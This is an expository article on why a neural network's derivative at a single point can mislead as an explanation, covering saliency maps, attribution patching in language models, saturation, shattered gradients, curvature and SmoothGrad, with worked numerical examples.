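# Why the derivative of a neural network at one point misleads, and what averaging derivatives recovers

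## Derivatives as explanations of a neural network

The derivative of a neural network describes how the network's output responds to a very small change in its input or in one of its intermediate values. Researchers use derivatives to explain what a network did, such as which pixels led an image classifier to label a picture "dog" or which internal signal led a language model to a particular next word. A derivative takes little compute, and it approximates a complicated function with a linear one, which people know how to interpret. But the approximation is only accurate near the point where the derivative is taken. Derivatives at single points are often noisy, close to zero for a feature that clearly matters, or specific to one context, so several methods average many of them.

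### Gradients, Jacobians and the linear approximation

A trained network is a fixed function $f$ that takes a list of numbers $x$ and returns another list. An image classifier takes the brightness of every pixel and returns one score per class. A language model returns one score for each *token*, which is a word or word fragment in its vocabulary.

A partial derivative is the rate at which one output changes as one input number changes and the other inputs stay fixed. The partial derivatives of a single output with respect to all the inputs form a vector, the *gradient*. With several outputs, the gradients are the rows of a matrix, the *Jacobian* $J(x)$, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which output $i$ changes with input $j$. Unless the function is linear, this matrix varies with $x$, so a *pointwise derivative* always belongs to one particular input or internal state.

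The Jacobian gives an approximation to the function nearby. For a change $d$ in the input,

$$f(x + d) = f(x) + J(x)\,d + \text{error}.$$

Dropping the error term is called *local linearization*. Taylor's theorem guarantees that, for a differentiable function, the error shrinks faster than $d$ as $d$ goes to zero, but it does not bound the error for a change of any definite size. In the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) review the popular explanation methods and find that every one they discuss contains some kind of linear model, because humans already find linear models intuitive.

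A small example shows how the approximation behaves. Let $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1^2 + 3x_1x_2$ and start at the point (1, 2), where $f = 7$. The partial derivatives are $2x_1 + 3x_2$ and $3x_1$, so the gradient there is (8, 3). (A second output, $x_1 - x_2$, would add the row (1, −1) and make a two-by-two Jacobian.)

| Change from (1, 2) | Linear prediction | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Raise both inputs by 0.1 | 8.1 | 8.14 |
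| Raise both inputs by 1 | 18 | 22 |
| Set $x_1$ to 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Set $x_2$ to 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Set both to 0 | −7 | 0 |

A step ten times as long makes the error a hundred times as large. The prediction for setting $x_2$ to zero is exact only because this function is linear in $x_2$ when $x_1$ is fixed.

### From derivatives to explanations

An *attribution* is a score for how much an input feature, or a component inside the network, contributed to an output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes attribution over inputs as the narrow problem of splitting one prediction into per-feature contributions. The gradient was an early candidate for these scores because it has one number per input.

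Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, defined the explanation of a decision as the gradient of the class probability at the data point being classified. Most tools of the time ranked features for a whole dataset, whereas this gradient explains a single case. One of their tests used four measurements from each of 150 iris flowers, and a classifier that separated *Iris versicolor* from *setosa* and *virginica*. The classifier only output labels, so they fitted a smooth approximation to it and differentiated that. According to the resulting explanations, *setosa* flowers were not *versicolor* because their petals were too small, and *virginica* flowers were not *versicolor* because their petals were too large. In an average over all the flowers, these two reasons would have counteracted each other.

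Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, brought the idea to large image classifiers. For an image $I_0$ and a class $c$, they linearized the class score, $S_c(I) \approx w^T I + b$, where $w$ is the gradient at $I_0$. They then took the absolute value of each entry of $w$, kept the largest value across the colour channels, and displayed the result as an image called a *saliency map*. Computing the map takes one backward pass through the network. Its brightest pixels are those where a small change affects the score most. For the maps they displayed, they averaged over ten cropped and reflected versions of the image.

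They also used the maps to find objects. In the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, the method had a 46.4% error rate, against 29.9% for the winner, though their network was trained with only image labels, a restriction the winner did not have. This result shows that the gradient carries information about where the object is, but a localisation score cannot show whether the network bases its answer on the highlighted pixels.

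An explanation's *faithfulness* is how well it predicts what the model does when the thing explained is changed. Mucsányi and colleagues call this soundness and warn against judging it by eye. A network may have used the grass in a picture of a dog, but a map that highlights the dog would still look right to a person who would also have looked at the dog. Faithfulness can instead be tested by changing the thing explained and measuring the effect on the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of AI models, proposes comparing attribution scores with measured effects by their correlation and by the average size of the gap between them.

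We can apply this test to the example function by scoring each input as its partial derivative times its value, which gives 8 for $x_1$ and 6 for $x_2$. Setting each input to zero on its own lowers the output by 7 and by 6, close to the scores. Setting both to zero lowers the output by only 7, although the scores add up to 14. No pair of scores can match all three results, because matching the single removals requires scores of 7 and 6, which sum to 13. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, proved for the attribution methods they compared that the scores match the effect of removing every possible subset of features only if the model behaves linearly. Whether scores are faithful therefore depends on the kind of change they are tested against.

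### Derivatives inside a language model

Most current language models are *transformers*. A transformer turns each token of the text into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. The attention module, in these models, carries information from earlier token positions to later ones. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, is a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately.

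Leaving aside some rescaling steps, the vector after a layer equals the vector before it plus an update from attention and an update from the MLP. This running total is called the *residual stream*. It has one vector per token position, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. At any depth, the stream is the original token vector plus everything the layers have added so far. The network is still nonlinear, because each update depends nonlinearly on the current stream.

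After the last layer, a fixed matrix $W_U$, the *unembedding*, multiplies the residual-stream vector to give one score, or *logit*, for each token in the vocabulary. A further step turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. The network does not normally apply $W_U$ to vectors from its middle layers. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) describes these vectors as "computational, but not directly verbal", so reading them as words requires some map from the middle layers to the final layer.

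*Activation patching* tests what an internal value, an *activation*, does by replacing it. For example, a model might complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". We run the model on that sentence and then on "The Colosseum is in", storing the activations from the second run. We then run the first sentence again, replace the activation at one layer and position with the stored one, and let everything downstream compute as usual. If "Paris" loses most of its lead over "Rome" in the model's output, the original activation carried something the answer depended on. Barez and colleagues define the effect as the value of some measure in the normal run minus its value in the patched run. Here the measure is the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". Some researchers patch in zeros or an average activation instead of one from another sentence, and the result can depend on that choice. Each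 swap also needs its own run of the model, so testing many thousands of places takes a lot of compute.

Patching takes a lot of compute, which is one reason researchers return to derivatives here. From any layer onwards, the rest of the network is a function of the residual stream at that layer, so it has a Jacobian. If the stream is $n$ numbers wide, the Jacobian from one position in a middle layer to one position in the final layer is an $n \times n$ matrix. Combined with the unembedding, it gives the first-order effect on every logit of a small change to the activation. Researchers use such derivatives to estimate the results of patching without doing it, and to draw graphs of how a model reached an answer. In Circuit Tracer, a 2025 method that Barez and colleagues describe, a Jacobian gives the strength of each connection between two internal features, with the attention patterns held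 fixed.

### Three questions and three averages

People bring three different questions to a derivative, and it is easy to take the answer to one for the answer to another.

*What would an infinitesimal change do here?* At (1, 2), the example function rises at a rate of 8 as $x_1$ increases. This is the only one of the three questions that the pointwise derivative answers exactly by definition. The answer is useful to someone who wants to make small changes. Ancona and colleagues mention adversarial perturbations, tiny alterations to an image that disrupt a classifier's output.

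A *finite effect* is the change in output when an input is actually replaced or removed. Setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the example function by 7, where the derivative suggests 8. Even in a linear model, derivatives and finite effects can rank the inputs differently. Ancona and colleagues imagine a forecast of capital in ten years, $C = 1.05x_1 + 10x_2$, from two investments. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second. But if the investor has put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first accounts for 105,000 dollars of the final capital and the second for only 10,000. Measuring a contribution also requires a point of comparison, here an investment of zero, and it is much less obvious what "nothing" would be for a pixel or an activation. Sarpong and Commey's central claim is that no attribution method is free of such assumptions.

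Averaging derivatives over several inputs summarizes what a feature tends to do across them. At (1, 2) the slope in $x_1$ is 8, and at (1, −2) it is −4. The mean is 2, which is a fair summary of the pair, though it is wrong for each input. Whether such a summary is wanted depends on the purpose. Baehrens and colleagues used gradients to avoid whole-dataset answers that cancel out local detail. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduced the Jacobian lens, treats local detail as a nuisance, because a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to produce a word with how the current text uses the corresponding concept.

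Statisticians have long had separate names for these quantities. In *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022) distinguish the derivative effect, the forward difference (the change in the prediction when a feature changes by a stated amount) and the average effect over a dataset. For nonlinear models, they recommend replacing derivatives with forward differences, and replacing the single average over the dataset with separate averages for regions where the effect is fairly uniform. This advice is sound for a table with a dozen columns, but harder to follow for a model with thousands of numbers at every layer and position, where testing each change requires a separate run and nobody knows in advance which regions are uniform.

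*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves that no saliency map can meet both a weak requirement of local sensitivity and the requirement that its scores add up to the total change in output from a reference input. The argument starts from the fact that a linear function of $D$ inputs has $D + 1$ parameters, the slopes and an intercept, while a saliency map has only $D$ numbers. Some disagreement between methods is therefore to be expected. According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Part of that disagreement may be error rather than a difference in what the methods measure.

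Methods of averaging derivatives also differ in what they describe. A *neighbourhood average*, as in SmoothGrad, takes the mean of the derivatives at many noisy copies of one input. It describes the effect of small but finite changes around that input. A *path average*, as in the integrated gradients of *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), takes the mean along a line from a reference input to the actual input. It describes the effect of replacing the reference with the actual input. A *corpus average*, as in the Jacobian lens, takes the mean over many texts and positions. It describes the effect an activation tends to have across contexts.

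## How a derivative at a single point goes wrong

A derivative taken at a single point can mislead in at least five ways. The function may be flat there even though the feature matters, or it may ripple so much that the slope is very different a tiny distance away. The slope leaves out curvature, so it mispredicts the effect of large changes. In a language model, it also depends on the rest of the prompt, and part of it lies along directions in which real data never vary. In all five cases the derivative is correct, and the error comes from using it to answer a question about a larger change or a different input.

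### Flat regions

Many networks use the function ReLU(z), which equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The standard example of *saturation* builds on it:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x).$$

This function rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays at 1 after that. At $x = 2$ its derivative is 0, so a gradient explanation assigns no credit to its only input, even though moving $x$ from 0 to 2 changes the output by 1. All the higher derivatives at $x = 2$ are zero too, so nothing measured at that point would reveal that the output drops when $x$ falls below 1. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (Walker, Jha and colleagues, 2023) takes the example from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*.

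Something similar happens in image classifiers. Walker and colleagues faded pictures in from black and tracked the class score. In one example, the score rose from 0 to 7.2 over the first fifth of the fade and much more slowly after that. An ordinary saliency map takes its gradient at the finished picture, which is in the flatter stretch. They judged the gradients from the steep stretch to be far better explanations.

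Language models have flat regions in the residual stream. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) ran a model on two prompts and stored the vector after the first layer at the last token. They then moved from one vector to the other in small steps, ran the remaining layers at each step, and measured how far the final-layer vector had shifted. For pairs like "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", the output barely moved at first, jumped in the middle, and then barely moved again. For a pair ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a nearly steady rate, as it did in models with random weights. The jumps became sharper as training went on and, within the two model families they compared, as models got bigger.

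A derivative at a real activation therefore tends to underestimate the effect of replacing that activation with one from an unrelated prompt, because the swap crosses a boundary that the derivative contains no information about. It would be much more accurate for the mist and dust pair.

Later work found these plateaus in more models. Janiak and colleagues had noted Google's Gemma models as an exception, but Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, report plateaus in six models, including Gemma-2-9B. When they slightly rotated the residual-stream vector at an early layer, keeping its length fixed, the activations at the second-to-last layer hardly changed. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) found that after a vector was injected into the residual stream, the component along that vector's direction shrank exponentially over the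 following layers, and the stream as a whole turned back towards its undisturbed direction. So part of the flatness seems to come from later layers damping any small disturbance that reaches them.

### Ripples and shattered gradients

Now take a function that is almost a straight line:

$$f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(1000x).$$

The function $f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ stays within 0.01 of $x$, so the two look the same on a graph of ordinary size. But its derivative, $1 + 10\cos(1000x)$, ranges from −9 to 11. The slope is 11 at $x = 0$ and −9 at about $x = 0.003$.

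| Step from x = 0 | Linear prediction | True change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.0094 |
| 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.0046 |
| 1 | 11 | 1.008 |

The derivative is useful only for steps of about a thousandth or less. Differentiation multiplies the amplitude of each ripple by its frequency, so a high-frequency ripple too small to matter in the output can dominate the derivative.

Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, showed that deep networks can behave like this before training. They built networks with one input, one output, 200 ReLU neurons in each hidden layer and random weights, then computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient drifted like a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar gradients. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, and the gradient at one input did not help predict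 the gradient at the next.

They explain this by counting paths. The gradient of a ReLU network is a sum over all the paths from a neuron to the output, and a path contributes only if every neuron along it is active. With random weights, different paths are uncorrelated, so two inputs have similar gradients only to the extent that they share active paths. Suppose each input activates half the neurons in a layer, and any two inputs activate a quarter of them jointly. Then half the neurons active for one input are also active for the other. Over $L$ layers, the shared fraction of active paths and the correlation between the two gradients both fall to $1/2^L$, which is about one in 17 million at 24 layers.

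A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output, as the residual stream does in a transformer. Each layer then has two routes, a direct one and one through the neurons. The two inputs share all of the direct route and half of the other, which averages to three quarters, so the correlation becomes $(3/4)^L$. It still decays exponentially, but at 24 layers it is about 0.001, compared with 0.00000006 without skip connections.

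Skip connections help more when combined with batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's values to a common mean and spread, and with a small factor $\beta$ that multiplies each layer's update. The correlation then falls only as $1/(\beta\sqrt{L})$ for deep networks with $L$ layers. As the running total of layer updates grows, normalization shrinks each further layer's contribution relative to it, so less of the gradient passes through neurons that differ between the two inputs. For 100 layers, Balduzzi and colleagues predict a correlation of 0.7 with $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.1 with $\beta = 1$.

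The same pattern appeared in convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Choosing starting weights that make a network exactly linear removes shattering at the outset. Networks of up to 198 layers started this way trained about as well without skip connections as comparable networks did with them.

We can't assume this result holds for today's language models. The theorems concern random weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expected shattering to decrease during training. Transformers also have skip connections and a form of normalization other than batch normalization.

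A measurement on a trained model is evidence against fine ripples. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, nudged a token's starting vector in a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and tracked the size of the disturbance through the layers. In the middle layers, the disturbance grew as the size of the initial nudge raised to the power 0.993 ± 0.007, where a perfectly linear response would give a power of 1. Ripples finer than the nudges would have disrupted this proportionality. For nudges below a certain size, 16-bit rounding error dominated the result, so this method cannot test them.

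This is consistent with the flat regions, because a response can be proportional to a small nudge and still be tiny compared with the effect of swapping in another prompt's activation.

### Curvature over a finite step

Even a smooth, well-behaved function bends. For a single output, the next term after the linear one is

$$f(x + d) \approx f(x) + \nabla f(x)\cdot d + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d^T H d,$$

where the *Hessian* $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. In the earlier example $x_1^2 + 3x_1x_2$, raising both inputs by 1 from (1, 2) gave 22 where the linear prediction was 18. The Hessian there has rows (2, 3) and (3, 0), and half of $d^T H d$ is exactly the missing 4.

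Researchers run into curvature most often with *attribution patching*, which estimates the effect of swapping an activation by multiplying the gradient by the change in the activation. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared these estimates with the effects of real swaps in models of 124 million to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error, as a share of the range of true effects, varied from 7% for Gemma-2-2B on a task about which numbers are greater to 69% for the small model Pythia-410M recalling facts.

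In their tests, the error depended more on the task than on the size of the model. On fact recall, it was between 42% and 69% for every model, including the two largest. On a task where the model must work out which of two named people a sentence refers to, it was between 15% and 22%. Some of the gap may come from how the inputs were changed, since the fact-recall tests put in a random token and the tests with two people only exchanged names. But the number task also used random tokens, and its errors went as low as 7%.

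Zhang and Wang found that the curved activation function of the neuron being changed does not account for the bending. The whole network's curvature with respect to the neuron was 2 to 66 times the neuron's own curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimates with the neuron's own curvature made them much worse. So looking at a component in isolation does not help predict whether its derivative will extrapolate well.

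*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) reports that four components account for 80% of the total error in GPT-2. Researchers who use derivatives to decide which components matter can still reach the wrong conclusion if the derivatives are badly wrong for only a few of them.

Adding the second-order term usually reduces the error, but not always. For Pythia-410M on the naming task, it raised the error from 22% to 47% because the swap was too large for a two-term expansion to be accurate. For the saturated function at $x = 2$, the second-order term is zero.

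Linear estimates have less curvature to miss close to the output. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, examined the last state before the output, where only a final normalization and the unembedding remain. For tasks with two possible answers, in models that do not cap their logits, the gradients at this state pointed in almost exactly the same direction for every pair of inputs. From the angle between that direction and the average change in the state, they could predict, before training a direction, the largest effect that patching any single direction could have. They also take the gradient halfway between the old state and the new one, which cancels the second-order term. In the example function, the gradient halfway between (1, 2) and (2, 3) is (10.5, 4.5), which correctly predicts a rise of exactly 15.

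A linear prediction made from the middle of a network still ranks the effects of a change roughly correctly. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers pushed the residual stream of 19 language models towards a chosen word at about half depth and measured how the probabilities of other words changed. A first-order prediction, made with Jacobians averaged over many texts, had a mean rank correlation of 0.70 with the measured changes. Shuffling the words reduced the correlation to almost zero. Rank correlation measures only whether the order is right, so the predicted sizes could still be far from the measured ones.

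### The rest of the prompt

The derivative of $x_1 x_2$ with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, so it depends only on the other input. Attention modules in a language model multiply in a similar way. They mix the vectors from different positions using weights that depend on those vectors. Jaca and colleagues split attention's response to a small change into two parts, both of which depend on other tokens: the changed content mixed with the old weights, and the old content mixed with the changed weights.

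The prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Eiffel Tower opened in" are the same up to "Tower". Information in these models flows only from earlier positions to later ones, so the residual-stream vector at "Tower" is identical in both prompts at every layer. But the next word should be a place in the first prompt and most likely a year in the second, so the derivative of the final "Paris" logit with respect to that vector will generally differ between them. Interpreting the derivative as the activation's meaning would then give the same activation two different meanings.

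Normalization makes the effect of a nudge also depend on the vector's length. The model rescales the vector to a standard length before each module, so when the same nudge is added to a vector twice as long, the module receives half as much of it. Jaca and colleagues also point out that rescaling removes any part of a nudge that only lengthens the vector.

*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* measures the squared size of the Jacobian from each position in a layer to each position in the final layer, and finds that a small fraction of the pairs account for most of the total. Many of these pairs link a position to itself or to a near neighbour. Others involve a few special positions that influence much of the later text or are influenced by much of the earlier text. Which positions are special depends partly on the text's content, although some recur across prompts.

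Jacobians from different prompts still have some structure in common. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) compares Jacobians from 50 prompts at a time in Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. At each layer, the directions on which the Jacobians act most strongly partly coincide, and the Jacobians' overall strengths are very consistent. An average over contexts would have little to recover if the Jacobians had nothing in common.

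### Slopes in directions the data never take

In real data, one input may never change while all the others stay fixed, as a partial derivative assumes. Suppose two inputs always have the same value, and a network has learned

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 100(x_1 - x_2).$$

On every real input the second term is zero and the output is $x_1$. Training can't remove the term, because it doesn't affect the output on any example. But the gradient is (101, −100), which makes both inputs look very important and opposite in effect. In real data the two inputs only change together, and the slope in that direction is 1.

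The gradient is also the direction of steepest increase, so it tilts towards slopes like these wherever they exist. Here it is almost perpendicular to the line containing all the data.

Tanyel and Ayvaz found the same pattern in language models. They prove that if a state is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part separately add up, to first order, to the effect of patching the whole state. Patching one part can therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole only if the other parts move the output in the opposite direction. In the toy function, changing both inputs from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1, while changing $x_1$ alone raises it by 101 and changing $x_2$ alone lowers it by 100.

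In a small Qwen model reading film reviews, patching a single direction trained to flip the model's verdict moved the answer three times as far as patching the entire state. Across the experiments, training directions to match the whole-state effect rather than to produce the largest possible effect removed most of this excess.

The reason such directions exist is less settled. Tanyel and Ayvaz cite work by Grant and colleagues in which interventions pushed a network's internal states away from those it normally produces and activated hidden pathways. Makelov and colleagues attribute one case to a pathway that is inactive on ordinary inputs, but Wu and colleagues dispute that explanation.

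A network can respond less to an unfamiliar change than to a meaningful one. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim built directions for concepts such as gender by averaging the differences between paired sentences ("He ran home", "She ran home"). Rotating an activation towards a concept direction usually disturbed the later layers more than rotating it towards a random direction. A mixture of two concept directions also took more rotation to leave the plateau than the network's sensitivity to either direction alone would suggest. If a single Jacobian determined the response, the boundary of the plateau would be an ellipse, whose equation has exponent 2. The exponent was about 2 for random directions and about 2.3 for concept directions.

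So a randomly chosen off-data direction is probably quite safe. The worrying directions are those found by searching for a large effect, and a gradient is one of these.

### Is the noise real sensitivity?

The argument against removing speckle from a saliency map as if it were noise is that the speckle reflects the network's real sensitivity, so the cleaned map looks nicer but is less accurate.

Adversarial examples are the best evidence for this view. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed each pixel of an image by a tiny fixed amount, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. In their best-known example, a classifier that had recognised a panda labelled the changed picture a gibbon, although people could see no difference. If the gradient were meaningless noise, following it should have done no more than following random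 signs. The changes were also finite, so the gradient was informative over more than an infinitesimal distance.

Ripples that look harmless in one input can add up over many. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each contains 150,528 numbers. Let the score be the sum of the ripple function over all of them, start with every value at 0, and change each by 0.00157, a quarter of a ripple. Increasing every value raises the score by about 1,740, compared with about 236 without the ripples. But if each value moves up or down at random, the score typically changes by only about 4.5. The gradient is therefore a good guide to fooling the classifier, but not to how ordinary camera noise affects it.

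A second line of evidence comes from adversarial training, in which developers train a network to answer correctly on inputs altered to fool it. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found that the input gradients of networks trained this way line up with edges and other visible features of the object, while those of ordinary networks look like noise to a person.

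Training against the worst case should give cleaner gradients. If each input may move by at most $\varepsilon$, the worst change is, to first order, $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Training therefore penalizes that sum, which pushes most entries towards zero and leaves those the network depends on.

The researchers differentiated both kinds of network in the same way, so the speckle reflects something about the ordinary network and can't be a by-product of differentiation. But a robust network's tidy map doesn't explain an ordinary network, because the two networks are different functions. Tsipras and colleagues also found that a robust network can be less accurate on normal images. A map that looks sensible to people isn't necessarily faithful to the network.

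For language models the evidence is more ambiguous. Jaca and colleagues made tiny changes to a prompt's embeddings and had the model always choose its top token, to remove randomness. The original and altered runs usually produced identical text until one token differed, and then the two answers quickly diverged. The output is therefore sensitive to small numerical differences, but this is not good evidence that the derivatives are noisy. When two tokens are nearly tied for first place, a very small, smooth change in the logits can swap them, and all the text that follows depends on which token was chosen.

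I.e., the same model can have a nearly linear response inside each forward pass and still produce unpredictable text.

### What belongs to the model and what to the question

An experiment in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) shows the difference between sensitivity and contribution. They trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then made a copy that expected values from −1 to 0, and adjusted the first layer's constants to cancel the shift. The two networks gave the same output and had the same gradient for every digit. But when they multiplied the gradient by the input, a common way to turn a slope into a contribution, the maps were different, even though the only change was which pixel value counted as zero. The gradient measured sensitivity consistently, but a pixel's contribution depends on what value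 it is compared with, and the method hadn't settled that.

Saturation and curvature cause problems mostly because people use a derivative to predict the effect of a larger change. Any network that computes more than a linear map must bend somewhere, and its derivative is still right about infinitesimal changes. The model does determine how large the mismatch is between the derivative and the actual effect, as we see when flat regions sharpen with training. Context dependence is a problem only for someone who wants to know what an activation does in general. Someone asking about one prompt would be misled by a derivative that ignored the context.

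Rapid fluctuation and steep slopes off the data are both properties of the model. Developers can reduce the fluctuation by training or building the network differently, and an attacker can exploit it if they don't. The slopes matter only if someone will push inputs in those directions. An explanation of ordinary behaviour can reasonably leave them out, but a safety test against deliberate attacks can't. Smoothing away ripples likewise helps explain ordinary behaviour but hides weaknesses that a safety test is meant to find.

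## Averaging over noise around one input: SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad averages the gradients at many noisy copies of one input. As the number of copies grows, the average approaches the gradient of a blurred version of the network. This gradient is also the slope of the best linear fit to the network's outputs over the noisy copies. A SmoothGrad map therefore describes how the network responds to moderate random noise, rather than giving a cleaner measurement of the original gradient.

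### The method and the first evidence for it

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, add random noise to every pixel value of an image, take the gradient of the class score at the noisy image, repeat this $n$ times and average:

$$\hat M(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(x + e_i).$$

Each $e_i$ is Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$, the *noise width*. "SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" reports that widths of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values gave the best-looking maps, and that using more than 50 copies hardly changed them. It displays absolute values for photographs and recommends capping the largest values, because a few pixels with enormous gradients can otherwise leave the rest of the map black.

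*SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise* conjectures that speckle appears because the derivative fluctuates sharply over tiny distances. It plots the derivative with respect to a single pixel along a path of small steps between two images that people could not tell apart. The derivative changes a lot along the path, although the classifier labels every image on it correctly. The paper also allows that the speckle might be a faithful picture of what the network does.

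The rest of their evidence was visual. They looked at maps for 200 random images and judged SmoothGrad's more coherent than those from plain gradients or integrated gradients. For images with two objects, they compared the maps for the two classes and judged that SmoothGrad distinguished the objects better. They said they had no ground truth for a quantitative test, and judgements by eye can't establish that the maps are faithful.

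### What the average computes

Let $E$ be the average over infinitely many draws of the noise $e$, and let $f_s(x) = E[f(x+e)]$ be the network's average output over the noisy copies of $x$. Moving $x$ slightly moves every copy by the same amount, so the gradient of the average output is the average of the gradients at the copies. With unlimited copies, SmoothGrad therefore computes the gradient of $f_s$, the blurred function.

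A second formula needs no derivative of the network at all. With one input, $f_s(x)$ is the integral of $f(u)$ weighted by a bell curve $p(u-x)$ centred on $x$. When $x$ moves, only the bell curve moves, and its derivative with respect to $x$ is $(u-x)/s^2$ times the curve itself. Since $u - x$ is just the noise,

$$\nabla f_s(x) = E[\nabla f(x+e)] = \frac{E[f(x+e)\,e]}{s^2}.$$

The second equality is *Stein's lemma*. With many inputs, the same argument applies to each one. A pixel gets a positive SmoothGrad value if the class score tends to be higher in the copies where the noise made that pixel brighter.

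The right-hand side is also a least-squares slope. Suppose we fit a line $a + b\,e$ to the outputs over the cloud by minimizing the mean squared error. At the minimum, the leftover errors multiplied by $e$ average to zero. Because $e$ averages to zero and $e^2$ averages to $s^2$, $b = E[f(x+e)\,e]/s^2$, which is the SmoothGrad score.

SmoothGrad is connected to LIME, a method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016. LIME runs a model on altered copies of an input and fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the outputs. In *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) studied a version for continuous inputs that uses Gaussian noise, weights every copy equally and fits an ordinary linear model. They proved that its expected result is identical to SmoothGrad's. On small networks with 2 to 15 inputs,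 including one that predicted the bankruptcy of Polish companies, the two explanations agreed closely after about 100 copies. The theorem doesn't cover standard LIME, which weights the copies by their distance from the input and usually favours explanations with few features.

On large inputs, SmoothGrad needs far fewer copies than the linear fit. In the bounds that Agarwal and colleagues derive, the number of copies grows with the logarithm of the number of input values for SmoothGrad, and slightly faster than the number of input values itself for the linear fit. For an image with 150,528 pixel values, the fit would need more than 150,000 runs of the model to have a unique solution, whereas a single gradient already contains a number for every pixel value.

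### Few samples and a changed question

The function $x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ has slope $1 + 10\cos(1000x)$, which is 11 at $x = 0$, with 10 of that coming from the ripple. Averaging a cosine of frequency $k$ over Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$ multiplies it by $\exp(-k^2s^2/2)$. Here $k = 1000$, so the ripple's contribution falls from 10 to about 6 when $s = 0.001$ and to about 0.00004 when $s = 0.005$.

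| Noise width | Expected slope at x = 0 | Typical error with 50 copies | Variation the line explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 7.07 | 0.6 | 89% |
| 0.005 | 1.00004 | 1.0 | 33% |
| 0.05 | 1 | 1.0 | 98% |

At width 0.005 the individual slopes still have a standard deviation of about 7. The average of 50 of them has a typical error of 7/√50, or about 1, which is as large as the slope we want to measure. Reducing the error to 0.1 would take 5,000 copies. With one input, the LIME-style fit is the better estimator. Fitting a line to 50 outputs instead of averaging 50 gradients gives an error of only about 0.2, because the ripple is much smaller in the outputs than in the slopes.

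Averaging more copies removes the sampling error but doesn't bring the answer closer to the original slope of 11, because that difference comes from the blur and depends only on the noise width. The correct slope is 7.07 for noise of width 0.001 and 1 for noise of width 0.005. Running SmoothGrad twice with fresh noise shows how much of the remaining speckle is sampling error, but not what the blur has removed.

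The last column of the table shows the share of the variation in output over the cloud that the fitted line accounts for. At width 0.005, even the best-fitting line describes the output poorly. It accounts for only a third of the variation, because the ripple's height of 0.01 is large compared with the distance the copies move.

The noisy copies are also much further from the input than the word "neighbourhood" suggests. For an image of 150,528 values between 0 and 1 and noise of width 0.15, the distance from the image to a noisy copy is about 0.15 times the square root of 150,528, or 58, and almost every copy lies within half a unit of that distance. For comparison, an all-black image is 388 from an all-white one. So SmoothGrad almost never samples a point close to the image. Sarpong and Commey list the distribution of the perturbations among the assumptions a study should report, because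 it determines which neighbourhood counts as local.

### What noise leaves unrepaired

Averaging over noise deals well with only one of the five ways a pointwise derivative can mislead, namely ripples. In a flat region, it helps if the noise reaches the sloped part of the function. At $x = 2$ on the saturated function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, noise of width 0.5 puts about 2% of the noisy copies on the slope, so the score is about 0.02. Noise of width 1 raises the score to 0.16, which is still far too low.

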